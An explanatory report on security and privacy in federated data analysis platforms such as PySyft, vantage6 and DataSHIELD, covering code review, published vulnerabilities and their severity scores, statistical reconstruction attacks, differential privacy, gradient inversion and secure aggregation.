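OpenMined's *Part 3*, from the PySyft tutorial, follows a fictional researcher, Rachel, who wants to study breast cancer data on the data holder's machine, which PySyft calls the "server". Using the invented data, Rachel writes a function that trains a simple classifier and returns its accuracy on the training data and on test data. She attaches an input policy, which names the datasets the function may use, and an output policy, which can cap the number of runs. While her request is pending, the server returns an error if she tries to run the function.

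In OpenMined's *Part 4*, the data holder's employee, Owen, reads the researcher's code, runs it on invented data and then on the real data, and approves the request. OpenMined warns reviewers to watch for malicious code. Owen has to finish reading the code before the trial on invented data, because the trial already executes it. The data holder also inspects the result before releasing it.

A hospital using vantage6 makes most of its decisions about which code to run in advance. Vantage6's program on the hospital's machine, called the node, receives tasks through the central server. It checks each task's container against the hospital's allow-list and runs only the containers on that list. The container provides some isolation. Any human review happens when the hospital writes the list, so a listed algorithm can run many times without anyone reading it again.

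DataSHIELD uses an allow-list of individual functions, and the data holder's software checks each call against it. This gives reviewers a fixed set of functions to study, but researchers can't run any analysis that those functions cannot express.

BastionLab is another platform for querying private data. According to its *Scenario*, it runs only operations on an allow-list, with no custom code, and a query that returns individual rows instead of an aggregate also needs the data holder's approval.

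NVIDIA FLARE jobs can include their own Python code. NVIDIA's documentation calls this "bring your own code" and describes it as a separate permission that each site can grant or withhold by role. The permission check covers only who submitted the job, so someone still has to judge what the code does.

OpenFL puts the review at the start of the project, when participants exchange the plan and the code. Foley and colleagues chose this partly so that a hospital's security staff could more easily evaluate what will run on their network. Any new code has to be distributed by hand again, so the arrangement suits long training runs better than trying several analyses in an afternoon.

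### Approved code inside the PySyft server

NVD's *CVE-2026-31220 Detail* (May 2026) describes two weaknesses in PySyft versions up to 0.9.5, which rely on the data holder to approve submitted functions. PySyft does not check these functions for dangerous operations, such as opening files or running system commands. It also runs approved functions inside the server process without proper isolation, so a malicious one can take over the whole server.

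PySyft arguably worked as its designers intended. Its purpose is to run researchers' code, and OpenMined's guide *Datasite Server* describes what the server offers as "remote code execution". The same guide presents manual review as the simplest form of data protection. The record describes no way to bypass that review, only harm that can follow after a data holder approves the code.

Jenkins, a widely used server for building and testing programs, involves a similar trade-off. According to CloudBees, a company that supports Jenkins, an administrator must approve the entire script if it is to run outside the Jenkins sandbox, while a script inside the sandbox has limited abilities. Kinetic, a tool for running jobs on remote machines, goes further. Its *Security and Threat Model* treats every user who can submit jobs as trusted and leaves protection against them to the surrounding infrastructure,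 through measures such as network rules and minimal access rights.

PySyft's users are in a different position, because data holders install it to serve researchers they do not fully trust. The security company SentinelOne argues in *CVE-2026-31220* that the approval gate is "a process control, not a technical sandbox". The data holder approves one function for use on the datasets the researcher named. Without isolation, that function can reach whatever the server process can reach, which may include other datasets and stored credentials. OpenMined's tutorial says the input policy gives the data holder confidence that the code will run only on the selected data. Malicious code could read other data despite that policy, so the missing isolation looks like a software flaw as well as a risky design choice.

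The criticism that PySyft does not check submitted code is weaker. Legitimate analyses also open files, and Python offers many ways to write the same operation, so an automatic scan would mostly catch careless attackers. The usual remedy for code injection, described in *Server-side code injection (Python)*, is never to evaluate a user's text as code and to look up permitted functions by name instead. PySyft could do that only by limiting researchers to approved functions, much as DataSHIELD does.

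OpenMined has issued no fix for the affected series. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-546* (2026), last changed in July 2026, lists 0.9.5 as the last affected version and no fixed version. The databases contain no reply from the maintainers, and the record's history in *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) shows no vendor solution or workaround.

OpenMined has since redesigned the platform. OpenMined's *PySyft v2* describes jobs that run in "sandboxed Python virtual environments" after the data holder approves them, but does not mention the flaw. The new version is a different package, described in OpenMined's *Syft-client*, and exchanges files through cloud storage such as Google Drive. An ordinary upgrade will not install it, so a data holder on 0.9.5 would have to migrate.

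The term "virtual environment" doesn't make clear how strong the new isolation is. In Python, a virtual environment normally separates libraries, which puts it near the bottom of the ladder in the UT Austin slides. A program inside one can still open any file its user account can open, unless the platform adds stronger isolation. For its newer federated learning tool, OpenMined mentions either Docker (a container system) or "local process isolation". A data holder should find out which one its installation uses.

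### Does the PySyft flaw deserve a 9.8?

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) lists the ratings behind that score, which assume that an attacker needs no account and no help from another person. GitLab's description of the flaw contradicts both assumptions, since it refers to "low-privileged users" whose code runs "once approved".

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, defines the rating for user interaction by whether someone other than the attacker has to act before the attack can succeed. Its example is an attack that works only while an administrator installs an application. A data holder who approves a function fits that definition. An ordinary researcher's account likewise counts as low privileges. Both ratings change from 0.85 to 0.62 in the exploitability formula:

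$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.62 \times 0.62 = 2.068$$

The damage ratings stay the same, so the total is $2.068 + 5.873 = 7.941$, which rounds up to 8.0. The four possible combinations are:

| Attacker needs an account | Someone must approve the code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9.8 |
| Yes | No | 8.8 |
| No | Yes | 8.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 8.0 |

The 9.8 score would suit a server that lets anyone register and approves requests automatically. FIRST tells scorers to assume the vulnerable configuration when an attack depends on one, and OpenMined's *PySyft* explains that data holders can have certain requests approved without manual review. But OpenMined associates self-registration with servers that hold only invented data, and says that only vetted researchers should have access to an internet-connected server with private records. The published description mentions neither open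 registration nor automatic approval, so 8.0 fits it better.

The score was added three days after the record was published, in an update that also listed the flaw as automatable, with no known exploitation. "Automatable" is hard to reconcile with a step in which a person reads the code. Still, 8.0 is a high score, and the lack of a patch matters more to a data holder than the difference between the two numbers. Until the data holder can migrate, it can run PySyft in a virtual machine that holds only one project's data and cannot connect to the rest of the hospital's network.

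### Enforcing the check on the right machine

An allow-list protects a data holder only if the data holder's own machine enforces it. In vantage6, CVE-2023-47631 let a malicious server bypass a hospital's list. OSV's *GHSA-vc3v-ppc7-v486* explains that the node skipped its check when a task was marked as belonging to an earlier one. The exemption makes some sense if the node has already checked the earlier task. However, the mark came from the server, so someone who had broken into the server could forge it and make the node run an algorithm the hospital had not permitted.

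The hospital was right to check tasks against a list on its own node, but an outside party could turn that check off. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-47631* (2023) classifies the flaw as insufficient verification of data authenticity. A node should apply the list to every task, or exempt tasks only on the basis of its own records. The developers fixed the flaw in version 4.1.2 and offered no workaround for earlier versions.

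OSV's *CVE-2023-47631* (2023) gives a score of 7.2, because the ratings count control of the server as a high privilege that the attacker must already have. The PySyft score did not count the required account and approval in the same way. The two scores therefore exaggerate the difference in severity between the flaws.

CVE-2024-21649 allowed an ordinary logged-in user, rather than a compromised server, to inject code. imfht's list *vantage6* dates the flaw to January 2024 and gives it a score of 8.8. It belongs to the same class as the PySyft flaw, but here nobody had approved the injected code. Logging in identifies the user, and an allow-list limits which programs that user may start, but neither makes the rest of the request safe. The component that starts the program has to treat everything the user supplies with it as data, not as instructions.

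Isolating programs from the host does not automatically isolate them from one another. A flaw in vantage6, for example, let a malicious algorithm read other algorithms' files.

### What a reviewer can catch

OpenMined's *Data Owner*, a guide to reviewing federated learning jobs, recommends that reviewers verify the submitter's email address and check that the job requests the right dataset and depends only on trusted libraries. They should also check that the script that accesses private data only trains the model and doesn't print or export raw rows. Approval applies to one version of the code. The approved job runs in a sandbox, where it can read the data folder but not change it, and the data holder can stop it at any time.

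A competent reviewer can catch most of what this list covers, because the evidence is visible in the submission. Libraries are harder to review because a ten-line script can call a library with hundreds of thousands of lines, which the reviewer usually judges by its name and reputation. Code that a program fetches while running may not be in the submission at all, although a sandbox without a network connection can block the download. The reviewer also needs expertise in both security and statistics. A security specialist may see nothing wrong with a function that averages a group's blood pressure, while a statistician would ask whether the group could contain only one patient.

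Reviewers' time is another limit. If a hospital receives 30 requests a week of 400 lines each, and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the reading takes one person a full 40-hour week. OpenMined's *PySyft FAQs* acknowledges that reviewing all code and results by hand is "intractably expensive" in many cases. Automated approval reduces this work, but nobody reads the requests it approves.

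OpenMined recommends an air gap for its most secure setup. One server holds invented data and is open to researchers. A second server, with no connection to the first, holds the real records, and employees carry code in and results out. This removes most of the ways an outsider could reach the private server. An employee can still carry out a file that contains private information, although OpenMined lists the risks of this arrangement as "None".

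### Results that carry private data

Isolation stops data from leaving except through the results, but a result can itself reveal something about the records. If the group in the blood pressure example contains a single patient, the average is that patient's exact reading. This disclosure occurs even though the program did what the reviewer approved, used a permitted function and accessed nothing outside its container.

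How much a result could reveal depends partly on its size. Rachel's function returns two accuracy scores. If PySyft rounded each to two decimal places, each could take 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00, and the pair could carry at most

$$\log_2(101 \times 101) \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}$$

Ten runs could carry 133 bits, about as much as 16 letters of plain text. Rounding and a cap on the number of runs therefore limit how much data the code can leak, although even one bit can reveal whether a named person has HIV.

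A model update with one million 32-bit parameters takes up 4 megabytes, enough space for 20,000 patient records of 200 characters each. Honest training does not fill that space with records, but a reviewer cannot tell what a million decimal numbers contain. OpenMined acknowledges in the documentation for its federated learning tool that someone might reconstruct data from a model's parameters, so it lists differential privacy and secure aggregation as additional protections, alongside manual review and read-only access.

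## Private data recovered from permitted statistics

Disclosure control means checking statistical results for information about individuals and withholding results that reveal too much. Statistical agencies apply it to census and survey tables. On a federated platform, the data holder can refuse results for very small groups, block functions that return too much detail, limit the number of queries an analyst makes, and log each one.

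### Limits on a single answer

DataSHIELD checks each request on the data holder's machine, both before and after it computes the answer. Avraam and colleagues list the default limits in version 6.3 of the base package, which include:

| Request | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Table of counts | At least 3 people in every cell that isn't empty |
| Subset of the data | At least 3 rows |
| Regression model | No more than 0.33 unknown parameters per record |
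| List of a variable's categories | At most 40, and no more than 33% of the number of values |
| Plot of values blurred with random noise | Noise variance at least 25% of the variable's own variance |

The limit on regression parameters exists because a model with as many parameters as patients can fit every patient's data exactly, and its parameters may then reveal individual values. With 100 patients, the default limit is 33 parameters.

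Analysts can see these limits, but only the data holder can change them. DataSHIELD's archived help page *Disclosure control* notes that research on rare diseases may need a minimum cell count of 1, which is the same as having no limit. It gives 5 as the most common minimum among organisations that release data and says that many census providers are moving to 10.

DataSHIELD also withholds some output entirely. Its regression functions do not return fitted values (the model's prediction for each patient) or residuals (the actual value minus the prediction), because adding the two gives the patient's actual value. Developers can overlook such leaks. Avraam, Burton and colleagues (2022) recall in *Statement* that an early version of a function for creating categories printed every value of a continuous variable to the analyst's screen. They changed the function once they noticed.

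The limits also hinder legitimate analysis. In *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*, Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues (2026) tried to divide the follow-up of lung patients in a public dataset into 100-day intervals. DataSHIELD blocked this because some later intervals contained too few deaths. After looking at a histogram, they used 30-day intervals up to day 330 and longer ones after that, which DataSHIELD allowed.

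### Two averages that reveal one patient

Suppose ten patients have an average age of 50, and nine of those ten have an average age of 48. The ages of the ten add up to 500 and the ages of the nine to 432, so the tenth patient is

$$10 \times 50 - 9 \times 48 = 500 - 432 = 68$$

Neither average reveals anyone's age by itself, and both groups pass a minimum size of 3 or 5. A minimum of 10 would block the group of nine, but the same subtraction, which statisticians call differencing, works on groups of eleven and ten.

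Rounding the averages gives some protection. If the platform reports them to the nearest whole year, the first total lies between 495 and 505 and the second between 427.5 and 436.5, so the tenth patient's age could be anywhere from 58.5 to 77.5. The range shrinks quickly if the platform reports more decimal places.

To catch differencing, a platform would have to compare each request with every earlier one, including requests from colleagues who might share their results. Even then it could not easily tell an attack from good practice, since careful analysts often leave out one unusual patient to see whether the result changes. On a live database, an analyst does not even need a second group, because asking the same question before and after one patient is added gives the same pair of averages. Avraam and colleagues advise data holders to prevent this by offering a fixed snapshot instead.

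Limiting the number of queries restricts attacks that need many, but does little against an attack that needs only two. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that someone with enough answers can rebuild most of a private dataset, even if each answer contains some error, as long as the errors are small enough. The review *Anonymization* points out that counts alone can be enough to reconstruct all the original records, which makes it hard to distinguish aggregate data from individual data.

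### 250 records recovered from means and covariances

Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) showed in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* that a logged-in analyst could recover a protected variable in DataSHIELD 6.2.0. The attack used two ordinary statistics, the mean and the covariance, which measures how far two variables rise and fall together. They tested it on 250 synthetic body mass index values from a DataSHIELD tutorial. The correlation between the recovered and true values was 1.0, and the largest error was 2×10⁻¹², close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

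The group of 250 was far above every minimum size, so DataSHIELD's checks allowed each answer. The analyst called only functions that data holders permit, without forging a message or stealing a password. The attack exploited a design limit and defeated the protection that DataSHIELD's allow-list is supposed to give. The time required grew roughly in proportion to the number of records, so a moderately large dataset's size offers little protection.

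Huth and colleagues also reconstructed the data in TensorFlow Federated, Google's platform for experiments. This is less surprising because its users write their own functions and the platform doesn't enforce minimum group sizes. For platforms that run models written in PyTorch, a machine learning library, the researchers built a proof of concept and argued that it applies to NVIDIA FLARE, OpenFL and PySyft. On those platforms, people who review submitted code may approve such an attack because the program computes nothing more suspicious than a simple regression.

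Data holders usually replace names with codes, so the recovered values come without names, but this offers less protection than it seems to. *Anonymization* recounts how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset by matching date of birth, sex and postal code with the voter register. An attacker who recovers one variable can repeat the process for others, and a few together may single out a patient. Partly for this reason, DataSHIELD's developers recommend coarser data, such as the month and year of birth instead of the full date.

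### Why noise failed and a privacy budget blocked ordinary work

Adding random noise to each answer seems an obvious defence. Suppose the true value is 68 and the platform adds an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. One answer might be 61 and another 80. If an analyst can repeat the question and the platform draws new noise each time, the average of $R$ answers has a typical error of

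$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{R}}$$

Averaging repeated noisy answers reduces the error, for example from 1 after 100 answers to 0.1 after 10,000. Huth and colleagues repeated their reconstruction up to 1,000 times with noisy means and covariances, and the errors averaged out in the same way. DataSHIELD did not limit the number of queries, so noise slowed the attack but did not stop it.

In differential privacy, a privacy budget limits how often a query can be repeated. Each noisy answer uses part of a total called epsilon, and the platform stops answering once the total is used up. Huth and colleagues tried budgets from about 0.01 to 1.1, and none allowed enough repetitions to recover the true data, even with the heaviest noise.

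Honest analysts ran out of privacy budget as well. A single covariance used all of it, even with heavy noise, so a basic analysis of two variables (their means, their variances and one covariance) was impossible at every noise level tested. Huth and colleagues concluded that differential privacy is impractical for platforms built around standard statistics. Their figures support this conclusion for small budgets and for methods that deduct from the budget separately for each mean and covariance. A data holder could allow a larger budget, but this would weaken the protection.

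### DataSHIELD's response

The researchers, from Helmholtz Munich and the University of Bonn, found the weakness while using DataSHIELD in the ORCHESTRA project and told DataSHIELD's developers three weeks before publishing. In October 2022 the chair of DataSHIELD's advisory board and one of the researchers jointly announced the weakness. Morgan and Hasenauer stressed in *Vulnerability in federated analysis software* that only a logged-in analyst with malicious intent could carry out the attack, and that DataSHIELD's logs would record it.

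In their longer statement, dated 11 October, the developers argued that the finding "does not materially change data protection" in studies with strong rules on access. They said that a single command that leaks data looks like any other command in the log, so they have to remove or repair the function. An attack in several steps has to call particular functions in a particular order, and software could search the logs for that pattern. The developers believed they could detect every multi-step attack they had seen, including the new one, but expected this to take substantial work. In 2025 Avraam and colleagues still described automatic monitoring, which would block such attempts in real time, as in progress.

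Blocking functions was quicker. DataSHIELD's notes for version 6.2 had already introduced a stricter mode for especially sensitive data, and its list of blocked functions included one that Huth and colleagues used in their demonstration. But the mode was optional, and a new installation started in "permissive" mode. Version 6.3.0 offers four modes and no longer starts in the permissive one:

| Mode | Functions blocked | Attacks it is meant to stop |
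|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0 | None |
| Banana (default) | 8 | Known inference attacks, which work out individual values from statistical results |
| Avocado | 14 | Known differencing attacks |
| Non-permissive | 23 | Both |

Huth and colleagues expected the stricter mode to become the default in version 6.4, but the change came earlier. The forum page *dsBase and dsBaseClient 6.3.4* (swheater, 2025) shows that users were discussing the release of 6.3.0 by May 2023. The package had reached 6.3.5 by February 2026 (Burton and Wilson, 2026, *dsBase*). A hospital still on 6.2 has to turn on the stricter mode itself or upgrade.

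Banana mode, the default, leaves differencing possible because analysts can still select subsets of patients. The add-on package dsTidyverse also allows row filtering in that mode, according to its DataSHIELD guide. A data holder who wants to prevent the attack in the ten-patient example has to choose avocado or non-permissive mode. Either choice burdens researchers, who select subsets whenever they study, say, only women over 60. Even the default can block legitimate work. A user named Bodil asked for help on DataSHIELD's forum after a test server would not generate random numbers, which have many innocent uses in statistics.

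Avraam and colleagues (2025) present these controls as one layer of several. A committee approves the project, the analyst gets access only to the variables the project needs, and a contract forbids attempts to identify anyone. They also recommend that a person check results before publication. This check keeps readers from learning too much, but the analyst has already seen the results.

### How much can depend on the analyst's honesty?

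Huth and colleagues argue that trusting analysts is not enough to keep data safe. If it were, they say, hospitals could pool their records and would not need federated learning. They also ask who would be liable if someone used an unknown attack, and whether a platform vulnerable to such an attack complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The comparison with pooled records goes too far. A researcher with a pooled file can copy it in seconds or lose it on a laptop, whereas the same researcher on DataSHIELD would have to mount a deliberate attack, leaving a record of every command. Minimum group sizes also prevent accidental disclosures by honest researchers. But the objection holds for a hospital that joins a federation because it doesn't trust some of the analysts, since a determined analyst can get around the minimum group sizes.

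Svennblad and colleagues, who include two of DataSHIELD's developers, gave the project's position in October 2026. They assume that the parties are honest-but-curious and do not collude, and they acknowledge that DataSHIELD offers no formal guarantee against the worst case. They know of no malicious attack of this kind on DataSHIELD. They write that if one happened, the logs would make it easy to identify the user, and the data holder could bar that user or the user's whole institution.

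This threat probably deters researchers with careers to protect. It would do little to deter an intruder with a stolen password, because the log would lead investigators to the password's owner. A data holder also has to read its logs to discover an attack, so the absence of known cases is only modestly reassuring. Barring an institution after an attack also doesn't make the patients' data private again.

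### Differential privacy in three French hospitals

*Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* (2025), by Ryffel, Créquit and colleagues, tested whether a formal privacy guarantee could work on real patient data in DataSHIELD. The study covered 149 people with metastatic lung cancer at French hospitals in Toulouse, Reims and Suresnes, and compared treatment before and after the first wave of COVID-19. The researchers chose DataSHIELD partly because alternatives such as FLARE often lack built-in disclosure checks. They wrote an add-on, dsPrivacy, in which each hospital adds noise to its results before sending them. Half of the authors work at Arkhn, the company behind the add-on, and the drugmaker Roche funded the study.

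Budgets near 1 made the results too noisy to use. The team settled on an epsilon of 5 for simple statistics and 60 for t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The table compares some of the results.

| Result | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose disease progressed | 118 | 118 |
| Men | 86 | 87 |
| Average length of first treatment, all patients | 217.2 days | 198.9 days |
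| Average before the first wave | 179.7 days | 189.5 days |
| Average after the first wave | 255.2 days | 287.4 days |
| p-value for the difference between periods | 0.09 | 0.051 |

The noise barely changed the counts, because one patient can alter a count by only 1. It distorted the averages more. In a hospital with 50 patients, one person treated for 1,000 days instead of none moves the average by 20 days, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change.

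The noisy results also contradict one another, so a reader who didn't know about the noise would suspect a mistake. The noisy averages for the two separate periods imply an average of about 238 days for all patients, but the noisy average for all patients is 198.9 days. The longest treatment in the noisy results is 1,359.5 days for the earlier group but 524.8 days for both groups combined, which is impossible for real maximums.

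Ryffel and colleagues emphasise that they reached the same conclusions with and without noise, which is true at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But the noise widened the gap between the periods from 75.5 to 97.9 days and brought the p-value to 0.051, so a slightly different random draw of noise could have made the difference significant.

The privacy gained in exchange was small. An epsilon of 60 allows one patient's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{60}$, about $10^{26}$, which is hardly a limit. Epsilon values add up under the method the team used, so the two t-tests alone used 120, more than a hundred times the largest epsilon that Huth and colleagues tried. The team did not apply differential privacy to the study's two main models, a linear regression and a survival analysis, because it judged them too complex for a moderate privacy budget.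 The trial shows that hospitals can install and run the method, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the study ensured strong privacy guarantees.

Including more patients would reduce the noise needed. Ryffel and colleagues estimate that the most demanding calculations need about a thousand patients, and in a group that size, the patient treated for 1,000 days would move the average by only one day. Adding noise once, to the combined result of all three hospitals, would also reduce the total amount. But the central machine would then receive each hospital's exact figures, because dsPrivacy does not yet include secure aggregation to hide them.

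*Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2026) proposes another approach, in which each site releases one set of noisy summaries instead of answering queries one at a time. Analysts can use these summaries to fit regressions that allow for differences between sites. Further calculations on the summaries cause no additional privacy loss because they don't use the patient records again. However, the sites have to choose the variables in advance, so an analyst who later needs another variable would have to ask for a new release.

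## What model updates reveal and how secure aggregation hides them

Like an average or a covariance, a model update is a result that leaves the hospital, but it can contain millions of numbers. The evidence supports treating leakage from updates as a threat. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, lists such leakage among the threats to federated learning, but also states that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users".

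### Why an update contains information about the records

Consider a model that predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds a constant. When the model trains on one patient, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error $e$ times the patient's value $x_j$, and the gradient for the constant $c$ is the error itself:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = e\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c} = e$$

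If the patient is 68 with a blood pressure of 150, and the error is 0.5, the three gradients are 34, 75 and 0.5. Dividing the first two by the third gives 68 and 150, the patient's exact age and blood pressure.

With a second patient in the batch, this division no longer recovers an exact age. Suppose the second patient is 40 and the error for that patient is −0.2. The gradient for age becomes 34 − 8 = 26, the gradient for the constant becomes 0.3, and the division gives 86.7, which is neither patient's age. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in neural networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. If only one image activates a neuron, that neuron's gradients reveal the image exactly. If several images activate it, the gradients reveal a blend of them.

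Language model updates can also reveal which words a client's private documents contain. The models store a row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and in some models training changes only the rows for tokens that occur in the text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) reports one test in which the changed rows identified 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives. For a hospital, the name of a rare drug could be revealing even if nobody recovers a sentence.

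A model update does not always determine the data that produced it. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other batch gives exactly the same gradient. Ten colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 1.5 million numbers, so the gradient of a model with one million parameters cannot identify them uniquely. An attacker who knows what photographs usually look like can still rule out most of the alternatives.

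### Recovering images under realistic training

Zhu and colleagues first reconstructed training data from gradients in 2019, by searching for data that would produce the observed gradient. Their public code targeted small, simple networks, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). In 2020 Geiping and colleagues recovered larger images from ResNets, a family of deeper networks. Much of the later work assumed that a data holder trains for a single step on one batch and then sends the raw gradient.

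In practice, data holders take many training steps before they report, and the update mixes the effects of all of them. Du and colleagues measured how well this protects images against reconstruction, using batches of eight small images. They scored the visual difference between each reconstruction and its original, and considered anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. One common type of attack scored 0.005 after one local step, 0.040 after two, 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight. The hospital with 600 records in the first section's example takes 60 steps per round. Du and colleagues also found that attacks worked well only on images below 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Even then, important details could be wrong, such as a reconstructed clock that showed no readable time.

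Guo and colleagues also got poor reconstructions after one to five passes through the local data. They advise data holders to use larger batches and more local steps, but larger batches mean fewer steps per pass. When the server knew the data holder's training settings, its reconstructions were better for batches of 8 or 16 than for batches of 1. A hospital that increases its batch size should therefore check how many local steps it still takes per pass.

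Du and colleagues found that attacks worked only early in training, and *CENSOR* (2025) attributes most of the threat to the first few passes through the data. So a federation that trains a new model from scratch is most exposed in its first rounds.

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker easier conditions: one image per batch, a known label and a single training step. Of five modern image models, only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture. They conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern image models when the server follows the protocol. Most of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, but their results agree with the two independent studies. They also report that small design choices can undo the protection. Two versions of ResNet-18 differed only in the order of operations within each block, but only one leaked.

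Their conclusion doesn't cover tables, text, or attackers who have a model of what the private images look like. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes an attack on tabular records that lets the attacker verify whether a recovery succeeded. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that leakage can accumulate over several rounds, so a test of one round may understate it. Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang (2026), in *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of 87 studies, reach a similar conclusion, that small batches leak and that averaging and local steps weaken the attacks without removing the risk.

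Sweden's privacy authority assessed this risk in a pilot where two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. It concluded that the model's weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that a project assesses its specific risks. The pilot used tabular data, so the reassuring results on images provide little evidence about its risk.

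### Text recovered from the average in 2026

For several years, text was harder to recover than images, because one wrong word may make a sentence meaningless, while an image is still recognisable with a few wrong pixels. In 2022, *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* reported recovering single sentences from batches of up to 128. The attacker in such work was usually the server, which sees each data holder's update.

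In November 2026 Shrikanth and colleagues showed that another data holder can recover exact sentences from the average gradient alone. The attacker follows the protocol and works out this gradient by comparing the shared model before and after a round. It then subtracts its own contribution and analyses the rest. It can also subtract the effect of each sentence it recovers, which makes the others easier to find.

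The tests covered three language models with up to six billion parameters, using film reviews, company emails and medical texts. In one setting, four other participants each trained on 32 short sentences from film reviews. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, and every sentence it reported was genuine. The highest recovery rate for large averages was 80.2%. Three earlier methods recovered no complete sentence in any setting.

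Several conditions limit the result:

- **Amount of text.** With 512 sentences in the average, recovery fell to between 41% and 43%, and it approached zero as the total grew further. It made little difference whether the extra sentences came from more participants or from larger batches.
- **Length.** The attack recovered every email text of up to 48 tokens, or around 35 words, when the average contained 32 of them. It recovered far fewer at 96 tokens, and a third of those it reported were wrong.
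- **Type of model.** It works fully only on models that process two parts of each layer side by side. A reduced version works on the more common sequential design, with more false results.

In their main experiments, Shrikanth and colleagues averaged raw gradients, which is simpler than the many local steps of ordinary federated averaging. They tested local steps separately, in 20 combinations of step count and learning rate, and recovery did not change, in sharp contrast to the results on images. Recovery was probably unaffected because the model moved very little between steps, so the update remained close to a plain sum of gradients. Even so, a federation should not assume that local steps will protect its text.

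The models also began with trained parameters, since hospitals and companies usually adapt an existing language model instead of building one. The finding that image attacks fail after the first rounds is therefore little reassurance for language models. Clipping, a common precaution that limits the size of the gradient, had no effect. Adding random noise prevented exact recovery at every noise level tested, but fragments of a sentence can be sensitive too. The section "Differential privacy" covers how much noise a formal guarantee requires.

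### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known protocol in 2017. Each pair of data holders shares random numbers, called masks, which one holder adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9 for one parameter. A and B share the mask 20, A and C share 4, and B and C share 11.

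| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 20 + 4 | 29 |
| B | 7 − 20 + 11 | −2 |
| C | 9 − 4 − 11 | −6 |

The server adds 29, −2 and −6 and gets 21, which equals 5 + 7 + 9. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel.

With ordinary arithmetic, a very large or very small message could still reveal something about the update. The protocol avoids this by using whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, the hospitals send 29, 98 and 94, whose sum, 221, wraps around to 21. If a mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is the message, whatever the update was. The range only has to be large enough to hold the true sum.

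Federated averaging uses a weighted average, so each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it. In the example from the first section, with 100, 300 and 600 records and changes of +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, the hospitals would mask 20, 30 and −60. The server would obtain only the sum, −10, and divide it by 1,000 records to get −0.01. The hospitals can mask their record counts the same way, so the server obtains only their total.

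A model with a million parameters needs a million masks for each pair of hospitals, but the hospitals do not have to send them. As *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) explains, each pair uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange to derive the same secret from public messages. Both hospitals then use that secret as the seed for a generator, which gives them the same long list of random-looking numbers.

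### Data holders that drop out

If hospital C loses its connection after agreeing on masks, the server has only 29 and −2. They add up to 27, but the true sum for A and B is 12. The extra 15 is the sum of the masks that A and B share with C (4 and 11), which no longer cancel.

The protocol prepares for this with Shamir secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces and lets any chosen number of them, the threshold, rebuild it. Suppose the threshold is two and C's secret key is 42. C picks a random slope, say 5, and draws a straight line that starts at 42. The points at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 47, 52 and 57, and C gives one to each hospital. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a line from any starting value could pass through a single point, so one point alone doesn't reveal the key. The real calculation also uses numbers that wrap around. When C disappears, A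 and B send 47 and 52 to the server, which recovers 42, recalculates C's masks and removes the 15.

Larger thresholds use curves instead of lines. In the version that *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describes, any group of more than half the participants can rebuild a seed, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

This repair creates a new danger, because a server could falsely claim that C had dropped out. It would then have both C's message, −6, and C's shared masks, and could calculate −6 + 15 = 9. *FederBoost* (2020) explains how Bonawitz and colleagues prevented this by adding another mask that each data holder generates alone. If C's own mask is 30, C sends 24 instead of −6. A server that lies about C and removes the shared masks gets 39, which still hides the 9.

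The hospitals hold shares of both secrets. For a hospital that dropped out, they reveal the key to its shared masks, and for a hospital that is still present, they reveal its own mask. An honest hospital never reveals both for the same participant. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists the resulting five rounds of messages:

1. The data holders publish their keys.
2. They distribute the secret shares.
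3. They send their masked updates.
4. They check that the server has told all of them the same thing about who is still present.
5. They send the shares that the server needs to remove the remaining masks.

Data holders stop if fewer than the threshold number remain.

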